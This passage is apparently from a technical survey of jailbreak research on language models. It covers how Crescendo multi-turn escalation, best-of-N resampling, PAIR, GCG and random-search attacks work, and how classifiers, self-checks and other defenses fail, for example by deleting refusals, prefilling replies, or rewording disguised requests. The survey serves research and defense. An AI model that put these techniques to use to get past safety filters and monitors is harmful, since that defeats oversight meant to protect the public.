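A filter that checks each message separately has little evidence of a Crescendo attack. A request to make an article angrier is harmless if the article is a complaint about parking, but the filter doesn't see the earlier turns that show which article it is. Blocking all such requests would block many ordinary ones. Developers can block a known DAN prompt by its wording, but a Crescendo conversation can be worded differently every time.

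A filter on the replies has a better chance because it can check the full text. Gemini's filter caught two of the ten texts. But some harms are hard to recognize even then. The team scored replies with two commercial moderation services, from Microsoft and Google, and neither had a category for misinformation. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could also consider where the questions are heading.

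### The profanity experiment

Russinovich and colleagues used Llama 2 70B to measure what each turn contributes. Because the model's weights are open, they could read the probability of each possible next token. They tried to get it to write a paragraph containing the f-word, asking first for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the word, and then for a paragraph using "it". Llama 2 usually began refusals with "I" (as in "I cannot") and compliant replies with "Sure", so they took the probability of "Sure" as the success rate.

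| Messages, in order | Success of the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using "the f-word" | under 1% |

Without the opening question, the final request succeeds only 17.3% of the time, even though the model has already written a history of the word.

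In the last row, the final request names the word instead of saying "it", which cuts success from 99.9% to under 1%, even though both versions mean the same thing and follow the same two questions. This fits badly with the team's explanation that the model produces enough related content to override its safety training, because all of that content is present in the last row and the model still refuses. The refusal seems to depend heavily on the wording of the latest message, and the earlier turns help partly because they give "it" something to refer to.

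The amount of related text does have some effect. In another test, the team cut the model's last reply before the final request to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as the text grew, except after sentences in which the model noted that the word was controversial. The chance still reached 100% when the team left out the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible.

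These results all come from one mild task on a model from 2023, and a reply that begins with "Sure" may still not complete the task. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for predicting results on dangerous requests or newer models.

### Whether the model has to write the context itself

The later article *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) concludes that models comply more readily when a request follows up on their own output. The profanity experiment can't establish this because it never replaced the model's replies with the same text from someone else.

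Microsoft researchers later made that comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025). They studied five successful Crescendo conversations with a small Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking. They also trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless exchanges using the model's internal representations. The classifier was right on more than 99% of ordinary single-turn exchanges.

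They then applied the classifier to the final, harmful reply of each Crescendo conversation. The more of the preceding conversation they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifier labeled as harmful, although the wording stayed the same. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the biggest drop. The results were nearly identical when they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, and the attack generally still worked.

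It therefore makes little difference whether the earlier replies appear as the model's own words or as part of the user's message. Their content still matters, though. If the model writes them, the attacker doesn't need to know the subject.

The classifier results are weaker evidence about why the attack works. All five conversations were successful attacks, so there were no failed ones for comparison. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so any long conversation might confuse it. Running it on long, harmless conversations that end with a sudden harmful reply would be a useful check.

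Circuit breaking gave much less protection against Crescendo than against other attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo 20 times on each of ten tasks, and the automatic scorer counted 54.2% of the runs against the protected model as successes. In the original tests of circuit breaking, single-turn attacks that the model had not trained on succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The automatic scores sometimes differed from the team's own judgment of success, so the team carried out the five conversations by hand.

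### The automated version

Russinovich and colleagues also built Crescendomation, a program that holds the conversation without a person. In each round, GPT-4 summarizes the target's last reply and writes the next question, guided by a description of Crescendo and examples of successful conversations. Like many other attacks, Crescendomation uses feedback to choose the next prompt. It is included in PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing toolkit.

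Three judges, also based on GPT-4, check the replies. The first decides whether the reply accomplishes the task and how fully. The second reviews that decision, because GPT-4 sometimes withheld a success rating from a reply that broke safety rules, even when it recognized that the reply did the task. The third looks for refusals. When it finds one, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's notes, so the attacker can try something else. The program can do this up to ten times per run.

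In the main test, the team made ten separate runs at each of 50 AdvBench tasks, with up to ten rounds per run. The table compares Crescendo with four other attacks, including CIA and Chain of Attack, which also use several turns. The target models are now obsolete.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
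| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| CIA | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The "any run" columns report ASR@10, counting a whole conversation as one attempt, so they reflect repetition as well as escalation. Ten runs of ten rounds can take up to 100 messages per task. Repetition also helped other attacks. On GPT-4, Crescendo led many-shot prompts by 19 percentage points in the average run but by 12 in the best of ten. Chain of Attack didn't benefit from repetition because the team ran it only once, with its usual parallel searches.

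The preprint describes Crescendo as 29% to 61% better than the other attacks on GPT-4. These percentages are the differences in success rate divided by Crescendo's own success rate. The differences are 16 to 34 percentage points.

As in best-of-N tests, false positives can build up over as many as 100 replies per task. The team checked the highest-scoring results by hand, which should have caught some of the false positives.

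The automated attack often needed very few turns. Another test paired 15 tasks with five models, and in 13 of the 75 pairings the quickest successful run took a single turn. Most of these involved political or vaccine misinformation or similar tasks, where the opening question was apparently enough. At the other extreme, sexually explicit writing took ten turns on Claude 3 and never succeeded on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

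People could still do better than the program. On 100 HarmBench tasks, the best of ten automated runs against GPT-4 succeeded on 91, and the team then succeeded on the other nine by hand.

### Human attackers

The largest test of human attackers is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the data company Scale AI. Experienced red-teamers hired for the study attacked four specially defended versions of a small Llama 3 model through a chat window. Up to three people worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. A reviewer and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

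On the three defended models that Li and colleagues could test fully, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful human attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defense. On the commercial system Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Best-of-N with standing instructions had about the same success rate, but on a different set of requests.

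Almost 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. This shows that skilled people use several turns when they can, but not that the extra turns made them succeed. The automated attacks each used a single turn, so the comparison changes both the number of turns and whether a person is in charge. People could also choose the temperature. Many of their tactics, such as hiding the request among odd symbols or putting it in a fictional frame, did not involve escalation. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one turn in a future study, which would separate the two effects.

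### More turns or just more tries

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker five chances to get a harmful reply. Sending the same request in five new chats might work just as well. If so, escalation would be little more than a slow form of best-of-N.

Many published comparisons can't rule out that multi-turn attacks succeed more often simply because they get more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. But if every request had a 35% chance of success on each fresh attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed for 88% of requests. The real figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but a fair comparison would measure it and set it against the five-turn result.

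*MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single prompts that had the same goals, allowing one attempt at each. Conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones did better than shorter ones. However, one attempt at a conversation includes several messages, and the single prompts came from ADV-LLM, whose suffixes may work less well on models outside the Llama family.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 review of multi-turn jailbreaks, includes a more direct test. It compared a direct request with two kinds of conversation of similar length. In one, the attacker kept rewording the refused request. In the other, called foot-in-the-door (FITD), the attacker started with safe questions and gradually made them more sensitive.

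| Target | Direct request | Repeated rewording | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

This is good evidence that a longer conversation doesn't help much by itself. It doesn't quite test escalation against resampling, because the retries all took place in the same chat, each after a growing record of refusals. Crescendo attackers delete refusals from the chat, and best-of-N attackers don't accumulate them because each attempt is separate.

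Results for fresh retries suggest that escalation would still succeed more often. When Beyer and colleagues sent the same plain requests repeatedly, the success rate also started at 12% but took 1,000 attempts to reach 71%. They used a different model, requests and judge, so this is only a rough guide. But if GPT-4o responded similarly to retries, a few fresh attempts would succeed much less often than escalation did.

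The choice of judge is a bigger worry. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that FITD succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time according to the attack's own judge, but only 18% of the time when that judge and two others had to agree. A lenient judge would also raise the scores for direct requests, but probably by less, because direct requests tend to produce plain refusals, while escalation produces many partly harmful replies that judges can classify either way.

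*SoK* also varied the order of the questions in a second attack. On all seven models, steadily escalating the harmfulness of the questions worked at least as well as keeping them mild or ordering them randomly. On Llama 3, escalation succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for a random order. On Mistral, escalation and random order both reached 100%. Order therefore matters mainly on models that are harder to jailbreak.

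### Putting a conversation into one message

If the conversation itself weakens the model's resistance, an attack should succeed more often when it is divided into several messages. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with requests disguised by a word-substitution code, sending each to a model once as a single message and once in pieces. The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%.

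The difference was larger on some individual models than in the averages. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, so chance could explain part of this, as they acknowledge. Their conversations also didn't escalate, since the early messages only supplied the code, one piece at a time.

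Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, started from real escalating conversations, the 537 successful ones that Li and colleagues had collected. They sent the users' messages to four other models, either one at a time or all together as a list. Sent one at a time, they succeeded on GPT-4o in 71.5% of cases. The lists succeeded in 68% to 86%, depending on the format. On Llama 3 70B, the lists did slightly worse, at 59% to 63% compared with 67%. (The 89% that Ha and colleagues highlight for GPT-4o counts the best of three formats, so it too includes repetition.)

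The comparison favors the lists in one respect, because the judge graded the answer to the whole list but only the last reply in the conversation. It also replays fixed messages, whereas the original attackers could adapt each message to the model's previous reply. Russinovich and colleagues found this limit when they reused successful Crescendo questions on other models. The questions still worked for most tasks, but almost never for the hardest ones.

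These experiments suggest that spreading an attack over several messages helps mainly by letting the attacker find out what to ask, and adds little once the attacker knows. To settle whether gradual escalation works better than resampling, an experiment would give both attackers the same number of messages and the same judge, start every retry in a new chat, and report how success grows for each.

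### Newer models

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang et al.) already ran part of that experiment. It tested Crescendo and four other automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges per request, then with only ten exchanges and no restarts. The table shows how the results on GPT-5 changed when three judges also had to agree.

| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
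|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 18% |

Crescendo went from last place to second. The smaller budget alone made no real difference to its score on GPT-5, which was 24% before the cut and 25% after, with its own judge. The same cut lowered Chain of Attack's score from 81% to 46%, and that of X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise the attack, from 57% to 32%. Extra tries within a run therefore explain much of the success of some multi-turn attacks, but very little of Crescendo's.

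In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing questions with X-Teaming's rules for revising and restarting. Repeating the whole conversation raised the success rate over the first few runs, much as it had between one run and ten in the original Crescendo experiments.

GPT-5 was far more resistant than GPT-4o, on which Crescendo succeeded 67% of the time under the same strict conditions. Outsiders can test only the complete system, so some of the improvement may come from OpenAI's filters and monitoring rather than the model's training. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so the 18% figure may not apply to the company's current models.

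## Adding feedback, search and combinations to cheap attacks

After a failed attempt, a best-of-N program scrambles the original request again without using anything from the reply. A Crescendo attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, and some other attacks use even more feedback. The table orders the main types by how much the attacker learns during the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker uses from earlier attempts | Access needed |
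|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing, except that the program stops after a success | Replies |
| PAIR, automated Crescendo | The wording of the replies and a judge's verdicts | Replies |
| Random search | The probability that the reply begins with a chosen word | Output probabilities |
| GCG | The probability of a chosen opening, and its gradient | Model weights |

A best-of-N attacker couldn't learn much from a refusal anyway, because nearly every attempt ends in one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, learning whether an attempt worked provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proposes that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each one reveals, and reports that tests on seven models closely followed this rule. Seeing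 the model's output probabilities or its written reasoning added about half a bit per query. Because a refusal alone reveals so little, that was enough to cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

### Learning from replies

Best-of-N needs only a small change to use its failures to guide later attempts. The model refuses if the random changes are too mild to disguise the request, and can't interpret it if they are too strong. *Babel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends a small batch of disguised requests, counts each kind of failure and adjusts the strength of the disguise. It succeeded on 82.7% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, using about 40 queries on average, compared with 41.3% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. Feedback may not account for the whole gain, because Babel also hides the request inside a harmless task.

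PAIR uses the content of the replies as well. An attacker model receives the goal and some general advice on persuasion, then writes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model uses the answer and verdict to write a new prompt. Automated Crescendo works in much the same way, except that its target receives the conversation so far, while PAIR sends each prompt in a new chat.

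In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran 30 of these searches in parallel for each request, with up to three prompts per search. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and 48% of those to GPT-4, but only 4% of those to Llama 2 and none of those to Claude 2.1. Successful attacks averaged 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete.

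GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests to Vicuna and used about 256,000 queries for each. Comparing query counts makes GCG look slightly worse than it is, because 256,000 is the fixed size of the search and the attacker runs it on a private copy of the model, where no provider can notice. But PAIR also took only 34 seconds and about three cents per request, while GCG took almost two hours on a data-center GPU.

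Feedback may have contributed less to PAIR's success than its design suggests. The first prompt in each of the 30 searches uses no feedback, and Chao and colleagues found that jailbreaks were most likely to come from the first or second prompt. Longer searches brought diminishing returns, and beyond 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore resembles best-of-N, except that a capable attacker model writes the prompts instead of a program scrambling them at random. Comparing 90 first prompts with 30 searches of three prompts each would show how much the feedback adds.

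An attack can work well on an easy target without using feedback. In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019, to write many different continuations of a harmful request, and sent each version to the target. GPT-2 received no special training and did not use the target's replies. The attack reached a success rate of up to 99% on a small Vicuna model and produced its prompts in as little as 45 seconds.

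### Searching with output probabilities

If a service reveals output probabilities, an attacker can measure progress even when the model refuses. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used these probabilities to guide a random search. The attack added 25 tokens to the end of a hand-written prompt. In each of up to 10,000 rounds, it changed a few neighboring tokens at random and kept the change if it made the target more likely to begin its reply with "Sure".

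The search worked much better from a good starting point. For difficult requests, the team began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. The table shows success rates on 50 AdvBench requests for three open-weight models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | With random search | Starting from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
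| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, the standard prompt failed completely, and random search barely helped. A prompt written for that model succeeded 72% of the time, and the full method then reached 100%. Most of the gain therefore came from a person adapting the prompt. On a model trained to resist GCG, the full method reached only 12%, but a different prompt containing an example of compliance succeeded 90% of the time without search.

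Anthropic didn't reveal output probabilities, which ruled out a direct search on Claude. The team instead reused suffixes found on GPT-4, which succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus. They then used a feature that let users write the beginning of Claude's reply. Combined with the hand-written prompt, it worked on every Claude model they tried and needed no search. These models are out of date, but the results show how much the best attack can depend on what a provider lets users see and control.

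### Comparing attacks by computation

Instead of attempts, some researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran used this measure for four kinds of attack: optimization-based attacks, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and combine prompts. They tested several model families and sizes, and fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's results. A curve of this kind has the form

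$$s(C)=s_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where *C* is the computation used, *s* is the success score, *s*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling and *C*₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to be more efficient than optimization-based ones. Starting both from the same state, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that rewriting also improved the prompt more effectively. The curve levels off at a ceiling, whereas the best-of-N power law keeps rising slowly towards 100%, so the two could give very different forecasts for a large attack.

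In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of GCG, PAIR and an attack that picks one of eight known disguises at random for each attempt, much as best-of-N picks random spellings. The table shows the average computation each attack had used per HarmBench request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time it had succeeded on half the requests.

| Target | Random disguises | PAIR | GCG |
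|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

On the largest model, GCG took about 18 times as much computation as random disguises. The computation GCG needed also grew much faster with the size of the target model, because GCG runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes in every round.

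However, the experiment allowed only ten rounds. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' compute formula, one GCG round on the largest model takes roughly 200 trillion FLOPs, so the attack reached 50% after about two rounds, when it had changed at most two tokens of the suffix. Much of that success probably had little to do with gradients. The model might have answered some of the requests anyway, or the judge may have marked harmless replies as harmful. The table is good evidence that a round of GCG takes a lot of compute, but it provides little evidence about a full search, which took 500 rounds in the original work.

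The ranking also depends on the target's training. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received further safety training. After ten rounds, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the retrained version, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, and so didn't prepare the model for GCG's strings of odd tokens.

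Computation is a poor measure of the effort needed to copy a jailbreak from the internet. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made prompts would count as an attack with zero FLOPs. It argues that such prompts quickly lose their value because developers patch them. Some do, but trying a copied prompt takes so little effort that it doesn't need to work for long.

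### Combining attacks

An attacker can also make each random attempt more likely to succeed. When the per-attempt success rate *p* is small, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, so an addition that makes *p* ten times larger cuts the number of attempts needed to a tenth.

Hughes and colleagues combined best-of-N with a many-shot attack by placing a many-shot prompt in front of the request and then applying random changes to both. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. With 100 examples in front, it needed 274 to reach the same rate. The preprint reports this as a 28-fold improvement, but those numbers give about 22. The many-shot prompt had rarely succeeded on its own, so an attack that looks nearly useless in a single test can still make another one much stronger.

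The saving in money was probably much smaller. If the examples were as long as Anthropic's, each prompt would have contained about 34,000 tokens, and 274 attempts would have used over 9 million tokens. Six thousand plain attempts with short replies might use 2 million. The combination mainly helps an attacker who can make only a limited number of requests, for example because a provider closes accounts that receive too many refusals.

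For other models, Hughes and colleagues used a version of PAIR to write an opening passage that would work for many requests. GPT-4o tested each draft on four requests at once and revised it up to 30 times. The team then added the finished passage to every best-of-N attempt. This raised the final success rate from 86% to 97% for text attacks on GPT-4o, and from 59% to 87% for audio attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method failed to produce a useful text passage for the Claude models, so the team used many-shot prompts for those.

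Combining attacks doesn't always help. Anil and colleagues found that a simple prompt trick made many-shot jailbreaking more effective, but that adding a GCG suffix gave mixed results.

Optimized attacks also benefit from repeated sampling. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one optimization step can take up to 100 times as much computation as sampling one more reply. By optimizing for fewer steps and sampling more replies, they reduced total computation by a factor of up to 100. The best results came at or near 500 replies per prompt, the most they tried. Some of this saving may come from false flags, which also accumulate over 500 replies. But the result is consistent with Halder and colleagues' finding that failures declined faster with repeated sampling when the prompt contained optimized text.

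### Stronger attacker models

How well PAIR and automated Crescendo work depends on the model that writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success followed an S-shaped curve as the capability gap changed, so a small change in the gap matters most when the two models are closely matched.

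If this pattern holds, an attacker who relies on one fixed model will find PAIR less useful as targets improve. The cause is harder to establish because more capable targets also tend to be newer and to have had better safety training, and either could explain part of the drop.

An attacker model also has to comply when asked to write jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tested three attacker models against Vicuna, the open-weight model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although they list GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three. They suspect that its safety training interfered and that it was hard to make it follow the required format. The most capable commercial models might therefore be less useful as attackers than a weaker model that complies. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it can scramble letters at random without an attacker model.

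### Where optimization begins

Hughes and colleagues write that best-of-N doesn't require optimization, and Microsoft's red team describes Crescendo in similar terms. Beetham and colleagues, however, derive their own best-of-N attack from an optimization problem. Suppose an attacker wants to add some text *q* to a request *x*. Let *R*(*x*, *q*) measure how strongly the addition pushes the target towards compliance, and let ρ₀ be the probability that an ordinary language model would write it. The attacker wants a high *R* but also text that still looks natural. The ideal attacker would choose each addition with probability

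$$\rho^*(q\mid x)=\frac{\rho_0(q\mid x)}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,q)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here β sets how much weight the attacker gives to natural text, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal attacker chooses from the same additions as the ordinary model but favors the ones that work, more strongly when β is small. Calculating this exactly is impractical, so Beetham and colleagues draw *n* additions from the ordinary model and keep the one with the highest *R*. In the published version, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how far this method can fall short of the ideal.

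The attack by Hughes and colleagues fits the same description if ρ₀ produces random spellings and *R* is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. In this broad sense, any attack that tries several prompts and keeps the best is optimization, so the word no longer distinguishes simple attacks from sophisticated ones.

A narrower definition would require earlier results to change the next attempt. It would exclude best-of-N, whose thousandth attempt is no better than its first, but include Crescendo, even when a person does it by hand, because the attacker builds on replies that worked and withdraws questions that the model refused. This is the most useful distinction because it also determines whether an attacker can send all the attempts at once. Among attacks that meet this definition, the amount of feedback increases gradually, from Babel's count of refusals to GCG's gradients. Andriushchenko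 and colleagues call their attack simple because it needs no gradients, second model or long conversation, although it may run for 10,000 rounds.

Whether feedback is used is a better way to classify procedures than attackers. Hughes and colleagues used feedback to write an opening passage, then repeated it with random changes made without feedback. The people who refined DAN prompts for months learned from many failures, but someone who copies the finished prompt may send it only once.

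## How defenses change the cost of repeated attempts

An attack that only repeats itself depends on attempts being cheap. A defense can make it impractical by raising the cost of a success, even if some attempts still get through. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of breaking a given request is

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{c}{p}$$

Hughes and colleagues estimated that a best-of-N attempt on GPT-4o cost about a twentieth of a cent in 2024. If 10% of attempts succeed, each success costs half a cent on average. A defense that stops 99% of those successes raises the average to 50 cents, which would deter almost nobody.

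The share of attempts stopped also doesn't show how the remaining successes are distributed across requests. Suppose a defense lowers the chance of success on every request from 10% to 0.1% per attempt. An attacker who tries each request 1,000 times will still succeed on about 63% of them. Another defense might block 99 of every 100 requests completely and leave the last one at 10%. It stops the same share of attempts, but the attacker can never succeed on more than 1% of requests.

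### Safety training and text normalization

Safety training lowers *p* without adding to the cost of each reply, but it is unclear how much further more training can lower it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied adversarial training, which generates attacks on a model and trains the model to resist them. They worked mostly with small models on classification tasks such as spotting spam. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear.

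This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a developer only has to train once, while an attacker has to work for every new input. Results on spam may not carry over to refusals, but Anthropic's training against many-shot jailbreaking had a similar outcome. It raised the number of examples an attacker needed without stopping the attack.

A provider can also try to undo an attacker's changes before the model reads the request. Zhang and colleagues tested this against best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B by converting text to lower case, standardizing unusual characters and collapsing extra spaces. After 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89 of 100 requests, the same number as without these steps. The steps don't put shuffled letters back in order, so the 100 versions of each request remained different from one another. The success rate on single attempts rose from 11.3% to 15.0%,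 probably because the model could read the tidier text more easily.

SemanticSmooth, a published defense, has a language model paraphrase the request five times and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. On the same model, it cut the average success rate of a single best-of-N attempt to 3.7%, but at least one of 100 attempts still succeeded on 67 requests. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which disguises the request as a programming task. SemanticSmooth cut that attack's success rate per attempt from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests on which it succeeded within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. Even these results overstate the defense's effectiveness, because its internal judge received the undisguised request, which a real provider wouldn't have.

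### A self-check and a separate classifier

The main experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* compared two other kinds of defense. One was SAGE, a self-check in which the model gives its assessment and its answer in the same reply. SAGE's creators reported that it stops 99% of attacks on average. The other was Llama Guard 3, which screened requests as a separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests for each combination of attack, defense and model.

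The table shows how many of the 100 requests each attack broke on Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the attacker sends | No defense | Self-check | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same text each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random letter changes (best-of-N) | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Request reworded each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Disguised request, same text each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Disguised request, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

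The self-check and the classifier failed for different reasons. Disguising the request raised the number that got past the self-check from 7 to 67, and rewording the disguised request added too few for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The classifier failed mainly because of rewording, which raised the number that got past it from 13 to 57.

A classifier tends to classify the same text the same way. When the disguised text stayed the same, 86 requests never got past Llama Guard, 10 got past it every time, and only 4 had mixed results. Rewording the text gives the attacker another chance to get past the classifier.

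The model can still refuse a request that gets past the classifier. Random letter changes got at least one version of each of 53 requests past Llama Guard, but the model complied with only 16 of those requests. The fixed disguise got 14 requests past, and the model complied with 13.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the defenses together, but combining them looks sensible because the classifier handled the fixed disguise fairly well and the self-check handled scrambled letters very well. The hardest case would be a request that is both disguised and reworded, because such requests broke each defense alone more than half the time.

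On Gemma-2-9B, the number of attempts a defense stopped was a poor guide to the number of requests it protected. With the self-check, 99.8% of attempts at the disguised requests failed, yet the attacker got harmful replies to 12 of the 100 requests. With the classifier, 95.6% of attempts failed and the attacker got harmful replies to 10. The classifier let through about 444 harmful replies in total, compared with about 23 for the self-check, but they were concentrated on fewer requests.

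A difference of two requests is too small to show which defense is better, since in a similar test of the self-check on Gemma, the attacker succeeded on 15 requests in one run and 8 in another. The 99.8% is the share of attempts that didn't produce a harmful reply, for whatever reason. It isn't a block rate, because SAGE has no filter that blocks anything.

Many of the successes were also fairly mild. In an earlier round of the experiment, which used a slightly different disguise, Zhang and colleagues had a model grade the replies that got past the self-check. The table shows how many requests still count as broken if at least one reply must contain specific, usable instructions.

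| Model | Any success | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 |

On the first three models, usable instructions made up a similar share of successes with and without the self-check, so the vagueness seems to come from the disguise, which encourages the model to fill in a template, rather than from the defense.

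### Resampling the verdict

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-check is vulnerable to repetition because the model generates its verdict the same way it generates the rest of its reply. At temperature 1, resending the same text produces a new verdict as well as a new answer. A model that recognizes a harmful request 99% of the time will therefore miss it about once in 100 attempts.

They tested this by lowering the temperature to 0. For comparison, they used SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the request is harmful and always runs that model at temperature 0. The attacker sent the same disguised text every time. The table shows how many requests were broken at temperature 1 and then at 0.

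| Model | No defense | Self-check | Separate screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness helped the self-check far more than it helped the undefended model or the separate screening model. This is good evidence that resampled verdicts caused many of the self-check's failures, at least on the three smaller models. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the self-check and the screening model could be due to chance.

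Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step with a fixed verdict, but their results only partly support this. At temperature 1, the separate screening model failed on more requests than the self-check on both Qwen and Gemma, so a fixed verdict can still be worse. Running the self-check at temperature 0 gave the best results on those two models. But an attacker could restore the variation between attempts by changing the text, as best-of-N did at temperature 0 on the commercial models of 2024.

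A self-check also depends heavily on the model that performs it. Under SAGE, Qwen and Gemma opened with a refusal in 97% of replies to the disguised requests, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 33%, often writing out only the analysis. Requiring an explicit verdict at the end, which Zhang and colleagues expected to fix this, raised the number of broken requests on Qwen from 22 to 86.

Zhang and colleagues measured only the effect on attackers, not the delay and computation that a separate screening step adds or the harmless requests it may refuse.

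### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on these costs for its own separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method of training these classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to block. The rules mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first system screened requests and replies separately. It added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successors.

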